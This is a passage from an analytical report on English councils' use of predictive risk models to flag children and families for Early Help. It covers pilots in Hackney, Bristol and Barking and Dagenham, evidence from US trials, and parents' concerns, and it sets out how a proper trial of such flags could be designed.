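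The project's backers said that more than 80% of the households the model identified as most at risk really were at risk. The claimed precision is high, but it means little without a definition of "at risk" or a count of the households the model missed. The developers admitted that it was hard to track what the alerts achieved because councils lacked baseline figures for comparison.

Hackney ended the pilot in October 2019. The council said the data were more limited than expected and varied in quality, so the system could not produce insights useful enough to justify more spending (Hackney Citizen, *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge*, 2019). It also told local Liberal Democrats, in answer to information requests, that the alerts had identified seven children it had not known about who would benefit from Early Help.

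Hackney had paid Xantura £361,400, or about £52,000 for each of those seven children. The comparison is harsh, since a pilot is partly a way to learn, and some of the payments may have been for other work. London Councils' innovation scheme contributed £91,400, about a quarter of the total, so the council's description of the project as "grant funded" is only partly accurate. Hackney could presumably have spent the remaining £270,000 on something else.

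It is unclear whether the seven children got any help. In 2018, the Data Justice Lab's researchers understood that alerts had already led to early interventions. In 2019, the council said that the alerts had run alongside its normal work and had not prompted any action. If the council was right, Hackney could have tested the alerts well by comparing them with what its staff decided without them, but its closing statement gave no figures for such a comparison.

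The council released one figure relevant to bias, that 17% of alerts concerned families on benefits. Judging whether the model flagged poorer families too often would also require knowing what share of all Hackney families were on benefits. The council said it did not tell families about the system because doing so could prejudice its work.

### Bristol

Bristol City Council built its own system. One of its data scientists told the Data Justice Lab's researchers that a "black box" from outside is impossible to explain because nobody really knows how it works. The council and Avon and Somerset Police set up the Think Family Database in the mid-2010s, joining about 35 sets of records on some 54,000 families. Their analysts used it to model three risks: sexual exploitation, criminal exploitation, and being out of education, work or training after leaving school.

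The analysts built the sexual exploitation model from the records of children whom agencies already knew to be victims. It gave every young person in the database a score from 0 to 100 according to how closely their records resembled those of the victims. Going missing or persistently missing school raised the score. The analysts included only facts that increase risk, so attending a youth club or having a strong network of relatives could not lower it. Like a model trained on triage decisions, it could give high scores only to children who resembled those the agencies had already noticed.

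In 2018 about 450 frontline workers could open the scoring system, and safeguarding leads in schools could later see scores through an app. *Predictive analytics*, from the national inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA), describes a weekly list that went to a police team. In June 2020 the police identified more than 1,000 children across the force area as being at heightened risk. Gary Davies, then Bristol's head of early intervention, told Community Care that if a child came near the top of a list, the professional leading their case got an email suggesting a review of their support plan. The council said that in one year it had assigned key workers to 243 cases with the highest scores. Staff asked the council's ethics board how to choose ten children to work with from a list of 100.

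Bristol's analysts calculated precision and recall every week and had an automatic warning for when they fell too far, which is more checking than Hackney is known to have done. But by 2018 the council had not evaluated how staff used the scores or whether the resulting support worked, and it had not consulted the families. The database won a public sector award in 2019, according to a favourable account by the OECD.

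The models received a less favourable review in 2023. Bristol and Somerset councils commissioned Social Finance, which had worked on Family Context, to assess the database. *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, published by The Bristol Cable in June 2026, reported that the reviewers found the database could help child protection staff respond sooner, but called the risk scores its "weakest element". Staff told them that girls they knew to be criminally exploited did not come up, and that some victims of sexual exploitation scored lower than people involved in burglary. The reviewers wanted to examine the models but could not find the source code or the variables, even though the system had been built in-house.

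In May 2023 Bristol shut down both exploitation models as "not fit for operational use". The decision became public through an information request described in The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026). Neither the council nor the police appears to hold records explaining why. Avon and Somerset Police says on its website that it monitors its models regularly and turns them off when appropriate, for example once they have served their purpose. It also says it created the exploitation models for the council, but the council credits analysts from both organisations in its disclosure.

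Without the code and test results, it is hard to establish how many children the models wrongly flagged. In The Bristol Cable's *How a police and council database is predicting if your child* (2021), Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch put the number wrongly flagged for sexual harm at about 90. Davies, who has since retired, has said that staff gave the scores little weight because they neither understood nor valued them. If so, the models did less harm than critics fear but were also of little use. But his account is hard to reconcile with the 243 cases that the council assigned because of high scores.

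The database itself is still running. Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* reports that Social Finance found it saved staff a lot of time and helped them offer timelier support, but does not mention the finding about the scores. Both findings can be true, and together they are some of the best English evidence for Redden's argument that staff may benefit from seeing a family's records together without any prediction.

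The third model is also still in use. It uses attendance, attainment and "vulnerability" data to identify pupils at risk of being out of education, work or training after they leave school, and the council's post-16 team uses the results. Schools with the app can see which pupils the model identifies, and the council expects about 130 schools to have it. Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's children's committee, says the model is the only predictive analysis the council now uses. The council has published a transparency record for its tools on the government's website, but the council's own account of the model gives no error rates.

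Bristol relies on its legal duties, not on consent, to use the records. Davies argued that asking for consent would mislead families, because agencies have to keep the records anyway. The council publishes a privacy notice and has consulted its elected youth council. Yet Wilding and Burgess write in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that few of the nearly half a million people in the database knew about it for many years. In 2021 the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation warned the council that "legality is not the same as legitimacy", in a report that stayed private until journalists obtained it.

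### Barking and Dagenham

In December 2018, ten months before Hackney gave up on its pilot, Barking and Dagenham council approved a £1.025 million contract for the consultancy EY to deliver OneView, another Xantura product. The council invited researchers in, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) is the fullest account of a predictive tool inside an English council. The researchers interviewed staff and read internal documents between May and September 2020. They did not measure the models' accuracy or what happened to families.

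OneView joined records from social care, housing, benefits and schools. The sharing agreements covered 1,418 kinds of data, including social workers' case notes, but the system had no police records. It gave frontline staff a written summary of what the council knew about a family and alerted them when a model predicted trouble. One model, for Early Help, estimated the chance that a family getting little or no extra support would need a social worker, or have a child in care, within nine months. The Early Help team got an alert only if that chance was above 80% and something specific had happened, such as an exclusion. The children's models went live in September 2019, and the council paused them in January 2020. The institute attributes the pause to a lack of capacity.

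The council had two kinds of evidence that the models worked. When its team ran a model on records from January 2019, 88% of the children it would have flagged later entered care. Again, the council reported precision but not recall, and social workers might already have been worried about every child the model flagged correctly. The council also cited "80–85% accuracy" in another London borough, without making clear who had measured it. Elsewhere, officials wrote that 55% of flagged cases in another borough had gone on to a statutory service. They took this as a sign that the model was right, though by the same measure 45% of its flags were wrong.

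A small test in 2020 was more relevant to Early Help. The team wanted to use a model to find 33 families whom council services did not know but who might come to need a social worker. They planned to ask frontline staff whether they would want to work with these families, but stopped after nine because the staff said they already knew all of them. The team disagreed. They counted seven of the families as unknown because those families had once had support and no longer did. The other two had changed status because of corrections to the records. Nine families are too few to judge a model by, but the test shows that a council has to define an "unknown" family before it can count how many a model finds. The council could also have found seven of the nine with a simple search for closed cases.

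Officials had agreed only on financial measures of success before they bought the system. By December 2019 they predicted savings of £1.13 million by the end of the third year, slightly more than the price of the four-year contract. They expected more than two-thirds of that to come from preventing families' problems from getting worse, which nobody had measured. They also expected the summaries to cut the time spent gathering information on a case by 10%, from 6 hours to 5.4. In another document from early 2020, staff were promised 40% less effort.

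Xantura argued that it could monitor a model for bias continuously, and one of its reports gave this some support. The report showed that an alert about reducing a child's level of support made too few predictions for children aged one and under, because there was little data on them. But for most of the research period, only one or two council staff could see these reports. In October 2023 the company withdrew its employees' consent to take part in the study, so the institute could not publish what they had said about how the system identified risks. Families knew even less, since interviewees said the council's consent forms mentioned neither OneView nor prediction.

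Staff were much happier with a version of OneView that the council introduced during the pandemic. It counted each resident's risk factors, such as age, illness or debt, and put those with the most at the top of the list for a phone call. The ranking used no machine learning, and workers could explain it to each other and to the people they rang. The council's chief executive, Fiona Taylor, wrote in the institute's foreword that the tool had potentially saved countless lives.

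Taylor also stressed that the study describes an early stage. The council has since bought the platform again under a different approach and changed its business case. In 2024, she wrote that OneView had so far mostly helped the council share data, and that using advanced analytics to find people who would benefit from early intervention was something for the future. This suggests the children's alerts had not returned by then.

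### Other councils

Southwark and Thurrock tried the same Xantura system as Hackney, according to CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System*, but neither appears to have published an evaluation. Suppliers' accounts are a poor substitute for one. In June 2019, an EY partner wrote online that OneView had supported successful outcomes for residents in Hackney and Maidstone. Four months later, Hackney announced that its system had not delivered the expected benefits. EY also presents the platform as part of a "significant transformation" in Barking and Dagenham's services in its case study of the borough, *One View*.

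In Manchester, whose shared database Redden's team studied, caseworkers saw a family's records but no score. Analysts used anonymised copies to try to predict when the council would record a child as being in need and which kinds of family needed which services. The council also used the database to estimate how many families would need an intensive therapy programme that is only viable above a certain number of cases. Bristol used its data in a similar way, and Davies told Community Care that an analysis of demand had helped bring £800,000 of extra staff and resources to the south of the city. Neither example shows that the forecasts were accurate, but planning services this way does not require anyone to flag a child.

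Outsiders have struggled to find out what other councils do. Fewer than a quarter of the Data Justice Lab's information requests succeeded, even though a single line naming a piece of software counted as a success. Of 85 successful replies to its general request, only three included an impact assessment. The *FoI Responses working paper* (2021) covers requests to councils specifically about data analytics in children's services, and these also produced little concrete information.

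### Poor data and missing tests

| | Hackney | Bristol's exploitation models | Barking and Dagenham's children's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2015–2019, as a pilot | About 2016 to 2023 | September 2019 to January 2020 |
| Precision | "Over 80%" | Measured weekly; no figure in the council's current account | 88% for one model, on old records |
| Recall | No figure given | Measured weekly; no figure in the council's current account | No figure given |
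| Comparison with unaided staff | None reported | None reported | Begun, stopped after nine families |
| Were families told? | No | Privacy notice, no consent | Not on consent forms |
| Reason for stopping | Limited, poor-quality data | "Not fit"; no records explain why | Lack of capacity |

Staff in all three councils complained about the data. In Bristol, arrest records contained false names and dates of birth. The analysts gave more weight to sources they trusted, but they did not own the original systems. "We can see data quality problems, we can't fix them," one said. Barking and Dagenham's system often misidentified households in hostels and shared houses, where it could attach one family's history to another.

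A manager in Camden, which matches residents' records but does not score them, told the Data Justice Lab's researchers that matching errors are hard to fix because a rule that is too loose merges different people, and one that is too strict splits one person into several. As with a model's cut-off, reducing one error increases the other. A loose rule might add a stranger's arrest to a child's record, while a strict one might leave out two years of absences.

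Blaming bad data is also convenient for a council or supplier, because it implies that the model would have worked with better records. Hackney may have been right about this, but the What Works researchers had full access to four councils' records and still could not predict well. A council therefore needs test results to know whether its data or the whole idea was at fault, and none of these three councils has published any.

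This also left the next council with little to learn from. When Barking and Dagenham's officials assessed the privacy risks of OneView in August 2020, Hackney had already dropped a system from the same supplier without publishing figures to explain why. The officials instead cited the unnamed borough's figure of 80–85%.

### AI in children's services in 2026

The latest national figures come from the Local Government Association, which surveyed heads of data in children's services in November 2025 and published the results in July 2026. It got replies from 110 of 151 authorities. Of those that replied, 79% were using AI in children's services, but only 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services. Another 38% had a strategy for the whole council, and 46% were still writing one.

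Most of this AI does not predict anything. Among the councils using it, 95% had Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, and 53% had Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises social workers' conversations. A tool for writing minutes was used by 10%. Ministers promote these kinds of use in their November 2026 guidance.

Few councils could build or check a model themselves. Of the 110 that replied, only 33% had staff working on children's data who used statistical analysis such as regression, and about half of those councils (roughly 18) said the staff were well trained in it. The share across all councils is probably a little lower, because those that did not reply were about twice as likely to be rated "requires improvement" by Ofsted.

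Councils' records are not ready for predictive tools either. Sixty per cent of councils said a lack of unique identifiers was a barrier to sharing data with partners such as the police and the NHS, and 71% received safeguarding files as email attachments. Records are hardest to link in Early Help, the service for which supporters most want a model. Only 28% of councils collected the NHS number for every Early Help case, while 79% did so for every child in care or on a protection plan.

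The survey is a weaker guide to the use of predictive tools, because respondents may not have counted a risk score inside a dashboard, or a regression that an analyst wrote years ago, as AI. The older count of 53 councils with predictive systems does not show how many still use them, and the Department for Education was also short of information when it called for evidence in March 2026. Bristol is confirmed to be using a model of pupils at risk of leaving school without a next step, but the model was not designed to decide who gets Early Help. It is not publicly known whether any English council now shows triage staff a predictive flag for Early Help.

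The Ministry of Justice announced in February 2026 that it too would use machine learning to identify children at risk and intervene early. The Bristol Cable described the technology as strikingly similar to Bristol's. Four months after the announcement, the newspaper reported what Bristol's own staff had thought of the scores.

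## What a flag does to social workers, families and outcomes

The English councils that tried flags published almost nothing about what happened to the children afterwards. For a flag to help Sam, a worker has to interpret it sensibly, the council has to have support to offer, Dawn has to accept it, and it has to work. Economists have run randomised trials of risk scores in American child protection, and British researchers have asked parents about flagging. Their work provides evidence on most of these steps, but hardly any of it comes from Early Help.

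### Two ways to misuse a score

A worker can defer to a wrong flag and offer intensive support to a family even though the form gives no reason to worry about them. A worker can also drop a valid concern because the model did not flag the child. Dropped concerns are harder to notice because nobody visits the family, whereas after a wrong flag someone visits and finds little the matter.

Leicestershire's results show that a flag, or the lack of one, should change a worker's mind only a little. Suppose the worker has read the school's form and thinks there is a 70% chance that Sam's family needs a support worker. The Early Help support model flagged 83% of the children whom staff sent to support and 67% of the others, so a flag should raise the worker's estimate only to about 74%. The lack of a flag should lower it to about 55%, which still favours offering support. Even these changes are too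 large if the worker has already taken Sam's absences into account, because the model also uses absences and they would be counted twice.

Overruling a model does not always help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. Requiring a person to make the final decision therefore protects families only if that person knows something the model does not.

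### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the most detailed trial of a score in children's services, run in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, and they choose about 30%. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly assigned households to two groups. For one group, the team could look up each child's score, from 1 to 20, after someone had read the report aloud. For the other, the screen showed no score. The trial covered 4,681 children.

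The score came from a logistic regression that predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection. Its AUC was 0.76. Vaithianathan and colleagues developed the tool. She and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial, but neither is an author of the study.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes using hospital records, which the teams did not see. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a difference that would arise by chance just under 5% of the time. The share of children with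 the very worst results on the index was 0.6% instead of 1.5%.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. None of the six measures was statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% level. The researchers had registered the measures in advance, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst-off children. They detected no change in new reports or in removals to foster care, but the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals.

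The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, although they did not have to consult it. They did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate high-scoring children more often, but they chose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without scores. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

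The score may have helped because it summed up the family's past in one number, leaving teams more attention for the new report. In their meeting notes, teams with a score were more likely to write about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

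Redden argues that staff could simply see a family's records together. Both groups in Colorado could open the same files, so the score seems to have added something. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any prompt to think about the family's history would have worked as well, and they did not test a one-page summary without a score.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. Even on assumptions that favoured the model, children would probably have been no safer than when workers chose how to use the score, and investigators would have visited more Hispanic and low-income families. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the score seemed to reduce those investigations. However, the whole trial included only 170 Black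 children.

### Other American evidence

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. New reports of maltreatment fell, but this is a little hard to interpret because teachers and neighbours have less reason to report parents whose child is in foster care. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. In StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron describes the score as a nudge to pay particular attention to a family.

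The effects of a score can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose computer system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams with scores investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more families to a less intrusive assessment, but these changes were small and shrank after the early months. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because morning and afternoon teams dealt with somewhat different cases.

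### What a person needs in order to decide

In the western county, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers have one hour for up to four reports, so a full team spends about an hour of staff time on each. A council like Wigan, with 18,449 contacts in a year, would need about 11 full-time staff to give every contact that much time. Many contacts need far less, but a worker with two minutes for a form has little choice but to follow the score.

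Workers also need to know what the score leaves out. The Colorado teams learned from worked examples that the score summarised the family's history and did not reflect the new report. A child with no history would usually score low, but state law required an investigation if the caller clearly described sexual abuse. The county had deliberately left the new report out of the model, partly to remind workers that their own judgment mattered. By that reasoning, the fact that the Leicestershire models did not use the referral form is less of a drawback, as long as triage workers know this.

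*Failing Our Youngest*, an audit of a Danish tool meant to help caseworkers identify children at risk of maltreatment, found that nobody had formally evaluated the tool, that its scores were inconsistent and that it discriminated by age. Caseworkers cannot judge when to disagree with a score if nobody has measured how often the scores are wrong.

Finally, disagreeing with the model has to be as easy as agreeing with it. The Colorado workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score. If an English council required a manager's signature to turn away a flagged child but not an unflagged one, workers would soon learn to follow the flags, and nobody would check the cases in which they had dropped a valid concern. A council should require written reasons for turning away both flagged and unflagged children, or for neither.

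### What social workers think

Workers who distrust a tool may ignore it. For its 2020 study of predictive models, What Works polled 129 social workers about uses of prediction, as Community Care reported. The most popular use was identifying families for Early Help, but only 26% supported it, while 34% thought that nobody should use predictive models in social work at all.

The poll is small and six years old. Even if the 129 respondents were a random sample, true support for the Early Help tool could have been from about 18% to 34%. Most English councils have since started using AI in children's services, which may have made social workers more comfortable with prediction or more wary of it. Claudia Megele, who chaired a national network of principal social workers in 2020, wanted councils to spend their money on tools that compile a family's chronology or route court orders to the right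 people.

In Denmark, preliminary findings on the research portal UC Viden suggest that social workers think algorithms can support a decision but cannot be the sole basis for one. How staff use a score may be more informative than their answers to a poll. In both the Colorado trial and the western county, where managers encouraged but did not require use of the score, teams consulted it in roughly three-quarters of the cases where it was available.

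### From an investigation to an offer

The American results may not carry over to Early Help, mainly because families can decline it. The Colorado teams were deciding whom to investigate, and an investigation does not need the parents' consent. If a score leads an English council to offer support to 100 more families and half of them decline, at most 50 can benefit.

The Colorado model was also more accurate than Leicestershire's, and it could draw on child protection history for 71% of the children. Many families at an Early Help front door have no such history. The Colorado model predicted removal from home rather than the decisions of triage staff. Grimon and Mills think group discussion may have contributed to the results, but a single worker may triage a form in England. Hospital admissions for injury are a sensible test of child protection, but they would not show whether a debt adviser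 had helped Dawn.

Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is closer to Early Help. The county scores newborn babies six weeks after birth and offers the top 5% of families its most intensive voluntary support (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025, *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*). Mothers hear about the scoring in hospital and get a postcard they can return to opt out, which is much more open than anything Hackney did.

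The Hello Baby model has an AUC of 0.93. In a test on past births, about 20% of the highest-scoring children went into care by age three, and this group included 54% of all the children who did. (The study's summary swaps these two figures.) About four in five flagged families would therefore not have had a child removed. This matters less when a flag leads to an offer of help.

Vaithianathan and colleagues test the model but not the support, so they do not show whether children were safer. They note that voluntary parenting programmes struggle to enrol families, especially those with the greatest needs. They also cite a review of randomised trials in which only two programmes significantly reduced maltreatment. Even an excellent model will not make children safer if families refuse the support or the support does not work.

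### What parents accept and fear

The survey of 843 parents in *Red flags!* was part of a larger project. It also included nine online focus groups with 36 parents, most of whom had used only everyday services, and interviews with 23 parents who had used family support or dealt with social workers. *Pre-problem families* (Edwards, Gillies and colleagues, 2024) uses the focus groups and interviews to examine what parents thought of prediction.

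Many parents accepted flags for difficulties that a family already had. One mother of a disabled child thought it was "probably good to be flagged up" if a family was struggling, since someone could direct them to help, or leave them alone if they did not need it. Some parents also saw the point of using data to decide where to put playgrounds and clubs. But predictions about problems that had not happened alarmed them. They worried that old or false records would follow a family for years, that teachers would treat a flagged child differently, and that well-off families would escape notice.

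By this standard, many parents might accept a flag for Sam, who has stopped going to school, but not for Leah, who seems to be doing fine. The answers may be more negative than they would be for Early Help alone, because the researchers gave some groups an example about families with police trouble, antisocial behaviour and domestic abuse, whom the government paid councils to find.

The survey shows more support than the interviews do. About half the parents were comfortable with councils, schools or social work teams routinely using linked records to target support. Trust was lower among Black parents, young parents, large families and those on low incomes. Only 39% thought it acceptable for councils to contract the work out to companies. The survey had no direct question about predictive models.

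Fewer than 35% of parents were confident that they would not avoid a service that joined up information about their family. Some of the others were presumably unsure rather than likely to stay away, but five of the mothers interviewed had already avoided a service because they feared how it would link and interpret their records. Among them, two had held back from going to hospital, one had taken her child out of school, and one had gone without mental health support.

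So fear of linked records keeps some people from getting help, though 23 interviews cannot show how many. The researchers found the interviewees through support organisations, social media and word of mouth, and half had at some point been the subject of a child protection referral. Most of their complaints concerned shared records rather than scores, so a council could lose a parent's trust in this way without using a model. In one case, missed medical appointments led to a section 47 investigation, although the hospital had cancelled them.

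Edwards and colleagues want parents to be able to see online all the data a council holds on them and to get mistakes corrected quickly. They also want independent reviewers to publish how accurate and useful the models are. These measures would probably reassure some parents, but not those who object to prediction itself.

### When no service is free to respond

Parents in both studies doubted that a flag would lead to any help. "People are asking already for help but they don't meet thresholds," said Naomi, one of the parents interviewed. If Early Help has no places, a flag adds a family to a list and takes up staff time without helping them.

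A flag can still be useful when support places are scarce. The Colorado teams carried out the same number of investigations with the score as without it, and children still seem to have been safer. A score could likewise help a council share out places, but only if the families who move up the list gain more from support than those who move down would.

When support is scarce, small differences between groups' average scores also lead to larger gaps in their chances of getting help. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) examines this effect using risk scores based on 37,201 case notes about 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system. In an invented example, families on one estate score slightly higher on average than families in a village, by 0.3 standard deviations. If the council can support half of all families, it will help 56% of those on the estate and 44% of those in the village. If it can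 support only one family in 20, it will help 6.6% on the estate and 3.5% in the village, so a family on the estate is nearly twice as likely to get support. This is fair if the estate has greater needs, but unfair if its schools simply keep fuller records.

Even without a model, a council in this position could at least count the families that staff agreed needed support but could not place, and use the total to argue for more money.

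### A trial that could measure the benefit

A trial at an English front door would need three arms: the referral form alone, the form with a one-page family history, and the form with the history and a score. Comparing the last two arms would show what the score adds, which the Colorado trial could not show. The model should score every child, but only staff in the third arm should see the result.

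A simple trial that chose at random which forms show a score would give misleading results. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) explains that workers change as they get used to a tool. Someone who sees scores on half their forms may start to pay more attention to school absences on the others too. The two groups of forms would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect of showing scores. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

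They recommend randomising workers instead. Some would always see scores, some never would, and others would either gain or lose access at staggered dates. This would show whether the effect fades, and whether workers who lose the score then do worse than colleagues who never had it. But the trial would need many workers. About 170 took part in Colorado, far more than most English front doors are likely to have, so several councils would have to join. Families who came back would also need to see a worker from the same group as before.

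A separate trial could test whether support helps the families whom the model flags. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes such a trial in Johnson County in the United States. Researchers scored people who had recently been in jail, sorted them into high, middle and low tiers, and randomly chose who would be eligible for outreach from a crisis team, which did not know anyone's tier. An English council could do the same with offers of Early Help when it has more eligible families than places. The results would show whether high-scoring families benefit most. This is far from certain, because a family in deep difficulty may gain less from a few weeks of visits than one whose problems have just begun.

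Referrals to social care would be a poor main outcome for a trial, because support workers visit families regularly and may report concerns. School attendance, hospital records and questionnaires for parents and children would be better. Researchers would have to count every family in each arm, including those who refused help, because otherwise they would compare willing families with a mixture of willing and unwilling ones.

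The trial should also look for harm. A second worker who does not know the scores could reread a sample of unflagged forms to find valid concerns that colleagues had dropped. Researchers should record complaints, refusals and unnecessary contacts for each ethnic group. These checks would miss parents who stay away from services. To measure that, researchers could compare how often parents accept a school's offer to refer them in areas that have announced such a tool and areas that have not.

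The trial would have to be very large. In an invented example, 15% of referred children have a bad outcome within a year, seeing the score leads staff to support one extra child in 20, and support cuts those children's risk from 40% to 20%. The overall rate would fall only from 15% to 14%. The table shows how many children a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, allowing for siblings having similar outcomes.

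| Situation | Fall in bad outcomes | Children in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Every family accepts support | 15% to 14% | About 27,000 |
| Half of families accept | 15% to 14.5% | About 110,000 |
| Every family accepts, but the trial covers only forms on which the worker and the model disagree | 15% to 11% | About 1,500 |

Even if every family accepted, two arms would need about 54,000 children, or 11 years of referrals at a council with 5,000 a year. Limiting the trial to cases where the worker and the score disagree would make it much more practical. Workers would record a decision first, and those in the score group would then see the score only if it disagreed with theirs. If that happened on one form in four, two arms would need about 12,400 referrals, which three such councils could supply in ten months. Randomising by worker would increase the sample needed for either design.

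The smaller trial could not show how far workers would defer to a score that was on the screen when they opened the form, because in this trial they decide before they see the score. The estimates also assume that the council can find an extra place for each additional child. If it cannot, the benefit may be too small for any trial of a realistic size to detect.
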